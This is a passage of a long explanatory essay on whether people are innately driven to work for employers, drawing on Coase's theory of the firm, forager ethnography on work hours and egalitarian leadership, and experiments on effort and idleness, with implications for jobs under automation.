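# Whether people are innately driven to work for employers, and what that implies for jobs under widespread automation

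## What the question is and how it could be answered

Most adults in rich countries earn their living by working for an employer, who sets their hours and tasks and pays them a wage. Some people think this arrangement suits human nature so well that it will outlast automation. If machines took over today's jobs, they argue, people would invent new ones because they need jobs. Others start from the same premise but conclude that mass job loss would ruin people even if they still had an income. Both conclusions depend on the claim that people need to work by nature, which can mean several different things.

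Work, in the broad sense, is effortful activity aimed at a useful result, whether or not anyone pays for it. Digging a vegetable bed and nursing a sick parent are both work. Employment is work done for pay under an agreement to follow an employer's directions within limits. Self-employment is work done for income without an employer, such as farming one's own plot or running a stall.

The part about directions comes from *The Nature of the Firm* by the economist Ronald Coase (1937), who found the same idea in the law of master and servant. A master had the right to tell a servant when to work, what to do and how to do it, while an independent contractor owed only the result. Someone paid on commission could still be a servant if the master controlled how the work was done. Coase also noted that a contract with no limits on the employer's power would amount to voluntary slavery, and that no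 court would enforce it.

Official statistics use the same words differently. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency behind most global figures, includes the self-employed in "employment". According to Our World in Data's *Share of workers who are employees vs. GDP per capita* (2026), this covers subsistence farmers and anyone who worked for at least an hour in the reference week. The ILO uses "employee" only for people whose contracted pay does not depend on the organisation's revenue. This definition is based on who bears the risk, not who takes orders. Some countries also class owners of incorporated businesses as employees, so a woman who runs a one-person company can be counted as an employee even though she has no boss.

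On this measure, a little over half of the world's workers are employees. Ruul's *The Freelance Economy Report 2026* (2026), from a company that handles freelancers' invoices, puts self-employment at 46.4% of workers in 2025, which leaves about 53.6% as employees. Ruul took the figure from the World Bank, whose series *Self-employed, total (% of total employment) (modeled ILO estimate)* comes from the ILO. The split has hardly changed in years. For 2017, Job Market Monitor's *Global Labour Markets* (2018) gave 3% for employers, 32% for people working on their own account and 10% for those helping in a relative's business, which leaves 55%. The share of employees varies widely between countries. In 2023 it was 93.9% on Trading Economics' *United States* page and 14.6% on its *Mali* page.

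These shares depend partly on what work is available, so they don't show what people prefer. Many stallholders would take a steady job if offered one. People often go into solo self-employment to escape unemployment and rarely leave wage jobs for it, according to *Trends in the World of Work* (2025), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Most Americans have no farm or shop to fall back on, so the American figure doesn't show that they like having a boss.

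### Three claims that sound like one

The first claim is that people by nature want something effortful to do. The second is that they by nature want others to value what they contribute. The third is that they by nature want to work for an employer, under someone else's direction.

A retired engineer who builds model railways alone in the attic keeps busy and may not care whether the hobby helps anybody. A grandmother whose daughters ring her for advice is useful without much exertion. Neither has an employer or, so far as one can tell, misses having one. Nor does having an employer guarantee activity or a sense of being useful. A clerk in a quiet office may have very little to do and no sense that the work matters.

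An experiment in which people choose a task over sitting idle supports the need for activity, but it isn't evidence that people want an employer. A finding that volunteers are happier than other people would, at best, support the need to be useful. To support the wish for an employer, researchers would have to show that people want direction even when they can be active and useful without it.

"Working for someone" can mean doing them good or doing what they say, which makes the distinction easy to miss. An article in The Conversation, for example, argues that work is a human need with evolutionary roots. On its account, early humans were poorly suited to their surroundings and made up for it with tools and knowledge. They came to depend on each other's skills, so they had to work "with, and for, others". It gives the case of an astrophysicist who has to call a plumber. The plumber works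 for her only in the sense of doing her a service. She does not tell him how to mend the pipe, and he may well run his own business. If the evolutionary argument succeeds, it shows at most that people need to be useful. Even that takes an extra step, because humans could have had to work to survive without coming to like it.

Pathless Path's *People Love Work* (2026), a newsletter essay from June, makes a stronger claim about the love of work and a more careful one about jobs. Its author, who is self-employed and has written on the subject for nine years, reports that people with enough money to quit are terrified to do so, and that those who control their own time still work five or more days a week. The essay holds that almost all humans crave work, but that work "sometimes has nothing to do with a job at all". The evidence comes from one person's acquaintances, who are probably disproportionately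 ambitious professionals. But the essay is right to distinguish work from jobs, and it ends by proposing "maximum work" as a goal in place of maximum employment.

Public opinion is much firmer about jobs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, cites a US poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Bharat Ramamurti published the poll in December 2025 in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Younger people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but even among them fewer than 30% did. Respondents also preferred a job guarantee to a basic income. A job guarantee is a public offer of a paid job to anyone in a defined group who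 wants one, and a basic income is a regular cash payment made whether or not the recipient works.

Sixty-seven per cent is a large majority, but the respondents gave a view about people in general, and they live in a country where nearly all workers are employees. A job is the main source of purpose and dignity that most of them have ever seen. Their answer may describe American society accurately without describing human nature, and it does not distinguish working for an employer from earning pay or having a purpose. Some of the voters in Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, mostly younger people and Democrats, did not share the majority's view, and wanted a basic income or rejected the idea that purpose rests on earned income.

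None of these writers defends the claim that people want a boss, and Coase, who stated it most plainly, did so to reject it. People seem to assume it without noticing, rather than argue for it, when they go from saying that people need work to saying that they need jobs. The claim still deserves a test, since the forecast that jobs will survive because people crave them depends on it. If people only crave activity or usefulness, they could satisfy that without working for an employer.

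### What would show that a trait is innate

An innate trait is a disposition that evolved by natural selection and develops in nearly all humans without teaching. Nobody can watch that evolution happen, so the evidence has to be indirect. One sign that a disposition is innate is that it appears in societies that have had no contact with each other, since neighbours may have copied it. Another is that it develops without lessons. Children everywhere learn to talk by hearing others talk, while reading usually takes years of instruction, and most societies in history did without it. An innate disposition should also persist when its usual reward is removed. For example, people still like sweetness in a drink that contains no calories.

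To test whether people are innately driven to work for employers, researchers could look at whether unconnected societies independently developed something like employment. They could also look at whether children take to having a boss without being trained in punctuality and obedience, and whether people who no longer need a wage still look for someone to work under.

These signs can mislead. A behavior can be nearly universal without being innate, as with making containers, which people do because people everywhere have things to carry. A rich man who keeps his job may be following the norm to work, a society's expectation that able adults of working age hold a job. A society without employers might still be full of people who would have loved to have one, just as humans liked sweetness long before anyone sold them chocolate. Better evidence is whether people accept when an employer arrives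 and offers them work, and how much the employer has to pay them.

Researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that employment today happens to satisfy older needs that other arrangements could satisfy as well. Hunger, for example, is innate, and most people in rich countries deal with it by shopping at supermarkets. People have no instinct for supermarkets, but closing them all tomorrow would still be a catastrophe. Similarly, we would expect people who lose their jobs to be miserable under either explanation, so their misery is not evidence for one over the other.

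The two explanations make different predictions about people who find substitutes for a job. A job supplies what psychologists call latent benefits, such as a structure to the day, company and status. If people want direction for its own sake, those who get all of these benefits elsewhere should still miss having a boss. If the rival explanation is right, they should hardly notice not having one. Chan and colleagues compared studies of the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and others, and found that in many cases activities such as volunteering and hobbies can provide benefits similar to those of work. This favours the rival explanation, but only moderately, because the review compares people with and without jobs, and a job combines direction with many other things.

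### Coase's test

Coase wanted to know why firms exist, and was not writing about human nature. Economists of his day taught that prices direct labour and materials to wherever they are most useful, with nobody in charge. This is plainly false inside a firm, where a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to. Coase therefore asked why anybody has a boss if prices can do the coordinating.

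Coase first considered whether firms exist because some people might like working under others. He reasoned that such people "would accept less in order to work under someone", and that firms would arise from that preference alone.

In a hypothetical version of the test, a weaver clears 100 a day at her own loom. An employer offers her the same weaving for the same hours in the same place, except that he decides what she weaves and when. The lowest wage at which she will take the job is her reservation wage. If it is 90, she is giving up 10 a day to work under direction. If it is 110, direction is a burden to her, and the additional 10 is a pay premium, the extra pay workers require to accept a condition they dislike. The value she sets on direction is *s* − *w*, where *s* is her income working alone and *w* is her reservation wage. This is plus 10 in the first case and minus 10 in the second.

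At a wage of 90, anyone could make 10 a day per weaver by giving orders, even pointless ones, as long as she still produced 100 worth of cloth, so employers would appear in every trade. At a wage of 110, an employer loses 10 a day on each weaver unless his organising raises her output enough to cover it, so firms appear only where they save more than the extra wages they pay.

Coase judged that "the opposite tendency" was at work, given how much people normally stressed being their own master. He gave this judgment one sentence and put the support in footnotes. One cites a 1934 article by Harry Dawes on the steel industry, which described better-paid skilled men leaving for shopkeeping and insurance work because they wanted to be independent. Another reports a common argument that the heads of small firms refused to merge into larger ones, apparently in spite of the higher income. A third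 mentions shopkeepers who were said to earn less than their own assistants. Coase took that as a sign that some people will give up income for the pleasure of directing others, but it could just as easily show a taste for independence. This evidence is much weaker than his reasoning, because all of it is anecdotal and the steelworkers, at least, were paid well enough to have a choice.

He also considered the reverse idea, that firms exist because some people love giving orders. If that were so, managers would pay to manage, but in most cases they plainly receive a salary for it. His own explanation was that using markets has costs. Buyers and sellers must find out prices and negotiate a new contract for every exchange, and a firm replaces these contracts with a single one in which the worker agrees to obey within limits. On this account, employment spreads because it is a cheap way to organise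 production, and it can spread even if workers dislike taking orders.

Real wages complicate the test because a wage reflects the preferences of the last person hired. If three weavers would accept no less than 90, 100 and 110, an employer who needs only one can pay 90, but an employer who needs all three and pays them equally must offer 110. A premium in a large industry therefore does not prove that everyone in it dislikes orders, and a small firm that pays no premium may have found the few people who don't mind them. But an innate trait is supposed to be present in nearly everybody, so a large group that demands more money counts against the claim even if other people would settle for less.

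### Wages as insurance

The example changed only who directs the work. Real jobs differ from self-employment in other ways, and the most important is risk. The American economist Frank Knight built a theory of the firm on this, which Coase quotes at length. In Knight's theory, someone has to guess what customers will want. Confident people do this, guarantee more timid people a fixed income, and keep the remaining profit or loss. They also insist on control, because few people would guarantee the result of another person's work without the power to direct it. In this account, a wage is a kind of insurance that workers receive partly in exchange for obedience.

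Suppose the weaver's 100 is an average of 160 on good days and 40 on bad ones, and the employer offers a steady 90. If she accepts, she may be giving up 10 a day for certainty. Employers usually supply the tools and find the customers as well. Suppose she values the certainty at 15 and the relief from maintaining a loom and chasing buyers at 5, but would need 10 to put up with orders. Her reservation wage is then 100 − 15 − 5 + 10 = 90. Someone who applied Coase's test carelessly would conclude that she wants to work under an employer, even though she would pay to avoid taking orders.

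UN DESA observes that people rarely leave wage jobs for solo self-employment, but this may reflect a wish for steady income rather than for an employer, since the same paper reports that unstable income is the norm in such work. In survey figures that Ruul reports for 2025, 86% of independent workers in the United States said they were happier working on their own, and the most common worry, named by 45%, was unpredictable income. The 86% surely overstates how well independent work suits people, because those who hated it would mostly have left before the survey. Still, the answers fit a population that likes having no boss but would like some insurance against unstable income.

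The test can also err in the other direction. A factory may be loud, dangerous or far from home, so a pay premium of the kind historians have looked for in early English factories could compensate workers for those conditions as much as for being supervised. This error is less damaging than the first. Workers who accept less than they could earn alone may be doing so for the insurance, whereas workers who demand more, despite the steady wage and the tools, must dislike something about the job a good deal, even if further research is needed to identify it.

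Coase thought Knight's theory failed to explain firms, because a contractor receives a guaranteed sum for finishing a job but nobody directs him while he does it. His objection helps in studying what people want, because if guaranteed pay and direction don't always occur together, researchers can look for cases in which only one of them changes. Workers can also get tools without taking direction. In the Lancashire cotton industry, Coase noted, a weaver could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit.

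He also dismissed Knight's remark that a worker would not accept another man's direction without a guaranteed income in return, calling it irrelevant to his problem. It is relevant here. The two economists disagreed about why firms exist, but both assumed that workers generally put up with direction for the sake of something else.

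## Work before employers: foragers and small farmers

For most of their existence, humans lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food. Farming began only about 12,500 years ago, and wage work became widespread much more recently. Any innate attitude to work must therefore come mostly from forager ancestors. Nobody can observe them, but in the 20th century anthropologists lived with foragers and small farmers on several continents and recorded how they spent their days. Few of these people had an employer, so the records show how much people work when nobody directs them, and how they react when somebody tries to.

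Evolution could hardly have produced a desire to work for employers if there were none. It could have produced something more general, such as a liking for taking orders, if people who followed a leader tended to do better than people who didn't. So how foragers treat their leaders matters here as much as how many hours they work.

Living foragers are an imperfect guide to ancient ones. In his 1972 essay *The Original Affluent Society*, Marshall Sahlins called them "displaced persons" because farmers and later industry had taken the better land. In Australia's fertile south-east, settlers killed many Aboriginal people and took their land before anyone had studied their way of life closely, so the classic accounts are mostly of desert groups. The foragers anthropologists did study had not lived in isolation. *The Dobe Ju/’hoansi* (Lee 2013) describes a Kalahari people, called the !Kung in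 older books, who may be the most studied foragers in the world. Since 2000 they have lived mainly in villages built around cattle. Their camps of the 1960s closely resembled the remains of camps 100 to 500 years old, but 500 years is a short time in human evolution.

Kelly (2013), in *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, rejects the idea that all foragers fit a single type. One group's habits are therefore weak evidence about human nature. A habit found in groups on different continents is better evidence, though those groups may share it because they face similar problems.

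### The dispute over hours

At a conference in 1966, Sahlins claimed that foragers worked less than people in industrial countries. Until the 1960s, most anthropologists had thought that foragers toiled all day to stay alive. Sahlins called them the "original affluent society". He reasoned that people can satisfy their wants by producing a lot or by wanting little, and that foragers wanted little.

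Sahlins relied mainly on two studies. In 1948, researchers in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, followed two small Aboriginal camps for a week or two each and found that adults spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food. Richard Lee recorded the comings and goings of a camp of about 40 !Kung for four weeks in July and August 1964. Adults went out for food on about two and a half days a week, for about six hours each time. Sahlins put this at 15 hours a week, while Lee put it at about 20.

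Lee soon saw how little time gathering food could take. The morning after he arrived, his new neighbours persuaded him to drive them to a distant grove of mongongo trees, whose nuts were their staple food. On the way they sang a song they kept for lifts, with the line "Those who work for a living, that's their problem!" In two hours of picking, each woman collected enough to feed one person for ten days. As Lee pointed out, the truck had saved them about six hours of walking, and they were well aware of it.

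The low figures depend on what counts as work. David Kaplan pointed out in his 2000 essay *The Darker Side of the “Original Affluent Society”* that Lee's 20 hours covered only hunting and gathering. When Lee later added making and mending tools, cooking, butchering, fetching water and firewood, and cleaning, the total rose to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women, far more than 15 hours. Lee thought this still compared well with industrial countries, where he reckoned people did about 40 hours of housework and errands on top of a paid job.

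Kaplan also doubted that the samples were typical. Lee's four weeks ended just as the three leanest months of the year began. One of the Arnhem Land camps consisted of nine adults from a mission station whom the researchers had persuaded to live on wild food. They had no children to feed. On the fifth day, several of the men got so tired of the diet that they set off to buy flour and rice.

His most important objection for this question is that people who aren't working may not be at leisure. The G/wi, another Kalahari people, rested in the shade from about ten in the morning until four because the heat in the sun could kill them. In 1974, high winds destroyed most of the nut crop in one !Kung area, and by August people had stopped foraging because, they said, there was nothing worth hunting or gathering. Other !Kung held back because neighbours would demand a share of anything extra. Many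 of them were also hungry. *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"*, a re-analysis of records from the 1960s, judged their nutrition and health precarious at best. So, at least for the !Kung, Sahlins was wrong to infer from short working hours that people's wants were satisfied.

### Counting hours in eight societies

Much better data came later. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) combined records that anthropologists made between 1972 and 1987 in eight small societies in Africa, South America and Indonesia. Most of these people grew crops or herded animals, and often did some foraging too. The anthropologists visited randomly chosen people at random times of day and wrote down what each was doing. Someone who was working in 40% of the observations presumably worked about 40% of the time. The records contain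 45,019 observations of 863 adults.

Bhui and colleagues counted nearly everything useful as work, including cooking, housework, childcare and gathering information. They then asked whether people who did more of their work for the market also worked longer. In simplified form, leaving out age and the differences between societies, they fitted the equation

*w* = α + β*c*

where *w* is a person's weekly hours of work and *c* is the share of those hours that were commercial, from 0 to 1. The number α is then the expected working week of someone who does nothing for the market, and β is the difference between that person and someone who does everything for it.

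For men, α was 45 to 47 hours and β was 10 to 15, depending on whether education counted as commercial. For women, α was about 53 hours and β was between minus 3 and 0. Bhui and colleagues got much the same result when they added time diaries from 14 richer countries. In their summary, men's work rises from around 45 hours a week to 55, while women's stays near 55. The extra hours may not mean more exertion, because men who worked mainly for their own subsistence seemed to burn at least as much energy as anyone else.

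These figures provide little direct evidence about working for employers, because "commercial" work included wage labour but also growing crops to sell, making things to sell, and shopping. A herder who raised his own cattle for market would count as doing commercial work even though he had no employer. Few people in the eight societies worked mostly for the market, so the estimates for such people are uncertain. Bhui and colleagues do not claim to know whether markets caused the longer hours. Only one of the groups, the Efe of the Ituri Forest in what was then Zaire, came close to foraging full-time. The Efe worked the second least overall, which gives Sahlins some support, but one group is not enough to show whether he was right.

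In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (2019), Dyble, Thorley and colleagues compared camps within one people, the Agta, who are foragers in the northern Philippines. This avoids the problem of comparing peoples who differ in many ways at once. The researchers visited ten camps and recorded what everyone was doing four times a day. In some camps, all the work outside camp was foraging. In others, up to 80% of it was something else, mostly farm labour. Adults had about a third of the daylight hours free on average, but less in camps that did more farming. Women in a camp at the 80% level had about 22 percentage points less of their daylight time free than women in a camp where all outside work was foraging, a difference of more than two and a half hours in a twelve-hour day. There was no clear difference for men.

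Few Agta own rice fields, so they do most of this farm work on other people's land. They seem to do it for what they earn, since the camps that did more of it were near farms and interested in the work. If they just liked being busy, they could have foraged longer. But ten camps are a small sample, and those that did more farm work may have differed in other ways.

People with no employer still put in something like a full working week once cooking and childcare are counted, so people don't need a boss to make them work. But nearly all of this work was necessary, so the hours don't show whether people crave activity. What they did once they had enough food is more informative. According to Lee's early reports, which Sahlins quotes, a !Kung woman could gather enough in a day to feed her family for three days, and spent the rest of the time resting, embroidering, and visiting or entertaining.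 Men who hit a run of bad luck might give up hunting for a month and visit and dance instead. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men spent much of the dry season gambling, sometimes for the metal-tipped arrows they needed for hunting.

If humans had a strong need for effortful, useful activity, we would expect foragers to fill more of their spare time with it, although dancing and embroidery do take effort and fierce heat may force people to be idle. Foragers seem to have wanted company at least as much as useful activity. The Agta spent 72% of their leisure within about ten metres of another adult. The Hadza long refused to take up farming, mainly because, as they told the anthropologist James Woodburn, it would be too much hard work. At most, this evidence supports a mild need for activity, which visiting, games and dances can satisfy as well as work can.

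### Keeping leaders in their place

Many foragers take steps to stop anyone from becoming their boss. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected examples from the Arctic, the Americas, Australia and Africa. Teaching notes from SIUE, a university in Illinois, list the methods roughly from mildest to most severe. People greet an overbearing man coolly, gossip about him and make fun of him. If he gives orders, they openly disobey. If he persists, they may ostracise him, move away from him or throw him out. In extreme cases they kill him. A leader is supposed to be generous and modest, not bossy.

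Boehm called this arrangement a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because the ordinary members of the group join forces to dominate anyone who would dominate them. P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* quotes him arguing that egalitarian behaviour "arises from dislike of being dominated". In another extract, in P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, he credits earlier researchers with similar observations. He says that Lee showed in 1979 that !Kung followers held back any man who might rise above the rest, and that Woodburn gave a similar account of three African peoples.

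Examples from many societies show that people on several continents use these methods, but not how often. Foragers also differ in how much they use them. McCall (2024), in *The Evolution of Equality*, proposes a scale from weak to strong egalitarianism. Weakly egalitarian groups have no real political hierarchy and only small differences in wealth and rank, and they may have nobody who needs restraining. Strongly egalitarian groups also have powerful norms of sharing and ways of enforcing them.

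In a later paper, Boehm assumes that people care as much about status, and are as inclined to form hierarchies, as chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas. On this view, foragers are equal despite that tendency because almost everyone would like to dominate others, almost nobody wants to be dominated, and the many can overpower the few. Some of Coase's shopkeepers seemed to value giving orders enough to lose money by it. Boehm's foragers would understand that desire but stop anyone from acting on it.

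This counts against the wish for an employer, but a group that ridicules a bully may object to his greed or arrogance rather than to being directed. Foragers do accept direction in some circumstances. Garfield, von Rueden and Hagen (2019) note in *The evolutionary anthropology of political leadership* that anthropologists have found some form of leadership in every culture they have studied. By the standards of the first section, following a leader is therefore a reasonable candidate for an innate trait.

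### Why people follow

Price and Van Vugt (2014), in *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, offer a theory of how such a trait could have evolved. They start from the problem that leading is often hard or dangerous. In one kind of Kalahari hunt, men chase an animal for three to six hours over 20 to 35 kilometres, and the whole camp shares the meat. A man who leads in war risks his life for land that everyone will use. Natural selection should weed out people who take on such effort and risk for nothing, so leaders must get something back.

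Price and Van Vugt think that followers reward leaders with prestige, which is status given freely to someone useful, rather than dominance, which is status gained by threatening others. Prestige has practical value. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who hunt and farm, the most respected men got no more food than others in normal times but were more likely to receive help when their crops failed. Followers show respect by doing favours for the leader and looking after his interests. This takes effort, so each follower is tempted to enjoy the benefits of good leadership and leave the effort to others. Price and Van Vugt therefore predict that followers will punish or shun people who disrespect a good leader.

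The bargain depends on whether followers can leave. A leader has to be useful to keep followers who can move to another camp, but he can rule by threats if they can't leave. Nomadic foragers usually can, and Price and Van Vugt report that their leaders rely on persuasion because they cannot compel people, and often lead in only one activity. The Navajo traditionally had separate leaders for war, peace, hunting, medicine and ceremonial song.

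Price and Van Vugt acknowledge that many evolutionary theorists doubt this kind of exchange can explain cooperation in groups, and prefer explanations based on competition between cultures. But the claim that matters most here, that people follow willingly when it benefits them and they can stop, doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

If the theory is correct, it is the best support so far for a need to be useful. People who enjoyed being valued for their contributions would have worked for prestige and received help in bad years, so selection could have favoured that enjoyment. Kaplan mentions a similar argument that hunters in three societies take on risky hunts partly to win recognition. The same essay also has evidence against a boundless need to be useful. !Kung men who had killed several large animals would stop hunting for a while and let others provide for them, and women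 rarely gathered more than a few days' food, partly so that freeloaders could not claim it. When an old man asked Lee for a blanket, Lee objected that the man would only give it away. The man replied that he had been giving all his life and now wanted "something for myself". These people seem to want to be valued for what they give without being exploited, and they expect something in return.

### Are modern bosses a mismatch?

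Price and Van Vugt suggest that people may have evolved to follow leaders they chose for their usefulness, but now work under managers somebody else appointed. They compare this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which evolved when both were scarce and now leads people to eat too much of them. They cite experimental evidence that people prefer leaders they have chosen to leaders imposed from outside. In most businesses employees have no such choice, which Price and Van Vugt suggest probably alienates them and makes them less willing to cooperate.

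This mismatch argument starts from the same evolutionary past as the argument that people need jobs, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about employers. On this account, employees dislike having a boss imposed on them for reasons that go back to their ancestors' camps, but they might not mind a boss they had chosen.

The mismatch argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, so the case against an innate wish for an employer shouldn't rest on it. The main business example is W. L. Gore, an American manufacturer where employees choose whom to follow and few quit. Gore may keep its staff for other reasons, and people who like choosing their leaders are more likely to apply there. Even if research firmly established that workers resent imposed managers, that would not prove the resentment is ancient. A person with no evolved feelings about leadership might still prefer a chosen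 boss, because people tend to choose bosses who treat them well.

### Foragers with chiefs and slaves

Some foragers lived in large, unequal communities. On the Pacific coast of North America, rivers full of salmon supported permanent villages of 500 to 800 people who had no agriculture. Price and Van Vugt describe powerful chiefs who controlled access to the fish and gave away or destroyed large amounts of goods to display their wealth. Slaves made up 7 to 15% of a typical community. Moving away was hard because the surrounding land was already occupied and food was concentrated in a few places.

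Such societies may once have been more common. Price and Van Vugt think that ancient foragers probably varied considerably in group size and density, and therefore in how far their leaders could coerce them. Gaps in the modern record make this more likely, because farmers and settlers took the richest land first, and that is where one would expect large settled groups. An explorer in 19th-century Australia saw 600 people camped together at a lake, living on its fish. If anthropologists had been able to study more such places, foragers might not have such a reputation for equality. Garfield and colleagues also think that male dominance hierarchies probably played some role among early humans, whose ape-like ancestors had them too.

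So the claim that humans evolved in societies without bosses is too simple. But a society with slaves is poor evidence that people like taking orders, because slaves obey when disobeying or escaping would be worse. An ability to submit when resistance is hopeless could well be innate, and Price and Van Vugt suggest that people evolved to adjust to the balance of power. That would help to explain why people tolerate harsh employers, but it wouldn't lead them to seek one.

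The Plains Indians of North America lived under both arrangements at different times of year. For most of the year they lived in bands of about 50, whose leaders had little power. In summer, 20 or more bands gathered to hunt buffalo under a chief, a council and a society of men who acted as police. After the hunt, the bands separated again. They evidently accepted a good deal of direction when a big hunt required it. If they had wanted direction for its own sake, they would probably have kept more of it for the rest of the year, although a chief may simply have had less to do in a small band.

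There is also a little evidence of how foragers responded to employers. The Yamana of Tierra del Fuego often worked for European farmers in the early 20th century. The missionary and ethnologist Martin Gusinde, whom Sahlins quotes, wrote that they worked hard in bursts and then rested for so long that their employers despaired. Sahlins adds that a dislike of prolonged labour was common among peoples newly employed by Europeans, including many who had never been hunters. Gusinde attributed it to the Yamana's "natural disposition", an explanation employers have long given for workers who won't keep their hours. It is hard to say how much the Yamana disliked the work without knowing what the farmers paid. Still, they had grown up without employers, and when they could work for one, they did so only in short stretches.

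## Laboratory experiments on effort, idleness and taking orders

We can't judge how much the Yamana disliked working for farmers without knowing what the farmers paid. In a laboratory, researchers set the pay and can change one thing at a time. For example, they can give two groups the same task for the same money and vary only whether anyone looks at the result, or who makes a decision. Psychologists and economists have used this method to study whether people like effort, whether they dislike idleness, and how much they will pay to avoid having someone else decide for them.

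### Is effort a cost or a reward?

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", which holds that when two options bring similar rewards, an animal learns to choose the one that takes less effort. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews a good deal of evidence for it. Rats learn to avoid the more tiring arm of a maze. People avoid the more demanding of two mental tasks, often accept a smaller reward to escape effort, and tense their frowning muscles when a task is hard. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* cites a study in which some people accepted physical pain to avoid thinking hard. Taken alone, this evidence would suggest that people have no need for activity and work only for what it brings them.

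Many animals work for food they could have for nothing, a behaviour called contrafreeloading. Jensen first described it in rats in the 1960s, and *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* lists about 20 other kinds of animal that do it, including giraffes and Siamese fighting fish. Experimenters have also seen it in people, and younger participants were keener than older ones to press a lever for candy or cash.

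Domestic cats are the best-known exception. In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) gave 17 pet cats equal amounts of food on an open tray and in a puzzle that they had to empty with their paws. Over about ten meals, none ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle. Dogs fall in between. In *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) offered 38 dogs a tray of food and a mat with food hidden in its folds. The dogs would search the mat while there was still food on the tray, but they did not prefer the mat.

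Many of the animal studies tested only whether animals were willing to do some unnecessary work, which shows much less than a preference for it would. In their survey of the literature, Rothkoff and colleagues place chimpanzees, one of our closest relatives, among the animals tested only for willingness.

One theory is that the animals work to learn where food can be found, in case the free supply runs out, rather than for the sake of effort. Consistent with this, gerbils go for harder-to-reach food when both supplies are hidden but take the easy food when they can see both, according to research cited in *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens*. Animals also work less for food when they are hungry and more when they have been kept in dull surroundings. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* notes that nobody has reported the behaviour in wild animals.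 It looks like something well-fed animals do when they have little else to explore. If humans are similar, they would want something interesting to do, and a game might satisfy them as well as a job.

Inzlicht and colleagues think that effort both repels and attracts. In a simplified version of their model, the value of attempting something is

*pv* + *r* − *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *v* is the value of the result, *r* is the pleasure of the effort itself and *c* is its unpleasantness. The law of less work in effect assumes that *r* is zero. Effort could attract people by raising *v*, as when they value a shelf more because they put it together themselves. It could also attract them through *r*, as when a mountaineer climbs because climbing is hard. Only a positive *r* would support a need for activity in the strict sense, and Inzlicht and colleagues found more research supporting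 a higher *v*.

Some of the pleasure in effort may also be learned. College students and children who were rewarded for finishing demanding tasks later persisted longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones. Some people enjoy hard thinking and seek it out, while others avoid it whenever they can, and these differences are stable over time. Such variation fits poorly with an innate trait, though a weak liking for effort could still be universal.

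Researchers still disagree about how to describe these findings. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle* argues that people are not inherently lazy but weigh costs against benefits. In an article for Neuroscience News, researchers go further, writing that people prefer the easy option only when the rewards are strictly equal. This is too strong, since people in many experiments gave up some reward to avoid effort. The article's better evidence is that children of about six smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy. By contrast, *A Piece of the Neuroeconomic Puzzle*, a review of research on exercise, describes an automatic pull away from exertion.

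People often give more to charity when raising the money takes effort, such as a five-mile run. But they are less likely to take part in the run when they can plainly see an effortless way to raise money for the same cause. If this holds more widely, some tasks that people now enjoy will lose their appeal once a machine can do them.

### Idleness and pointless work

The best-known experiments on idleness are in *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* (Hsee, Yang and Wang, 2010). Big Think reports that in the first one, nearly a hundred students filled in a survey and then had 15 minutes before the next. They spent the time either walking to a distant place to hand in the first survey or waiting with nothing to do. Florida Tech's *A Busy Bee is a Happy Be* explains that half of the students had a choice, and that the researchers offered some of these students candy as a reason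 to walk. Students tended to wait if they had no reason to walk, but more of them walked when they were given one. The researchers assigned the other half to walk or wait. Those who walked were happier afterwards than those who waited, even when they had no choice.

According to the blog The Team W, participants in a second experiment preferred to sit idle if they could only rebuild a bracelet as it had been, but preferred to work if they could turn it into a new design. As in the first experiment, those who kept busy reported feeling happier.

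These results support a need for activity, but the alternative was unusually bleak. People with free time seldom sit and do nothing for 15 minutes. They read, talk to each other or look at their phones, so disliking an empty wait doesn't mean disliking leisure. The happiness of the students who had to walk doesn't show that people enjoy following orders, because those who had to wait were following orders too and differed only in not walking.

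Hsee and colleagues suggest that many of the goals people pursue may be little more than excuses for keeping busy. If so, a job is one excuse among many, and candy can serve the same purpose. According to the British Psychological Society's digest of the study, they also suggest that because people won't choose futile activity by themselves, governments might make idle citizens happier by having them build useless bridges, and householders might let in some mice to give an idle housekeeper something to clean up after.

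In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) tested what happens when workers can see that their work is pointless. They asked 104 MIT students to find pairs of the letter *s* on sheets of random letters. The first sheet paid 55 cents, and each sheet after that paid 5 cents less, until the student chose to stop. The wage at which students stopped shows their reservation wage.

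One group wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. For a second group, the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them. For a third, he fed them straight into a shredder. The lowest pay students would accept for a sheet averaged about 15, 26 and 28 cents, respectively. Almost half of the first group kept working until the pay reached zero. The third group did the least work, even though they could have cheated undetected, which should have made the work more attractive. The gap between the second and third groups was small enough to be chance, so being ignored discouraged students about as much as seeing their work destroyed.

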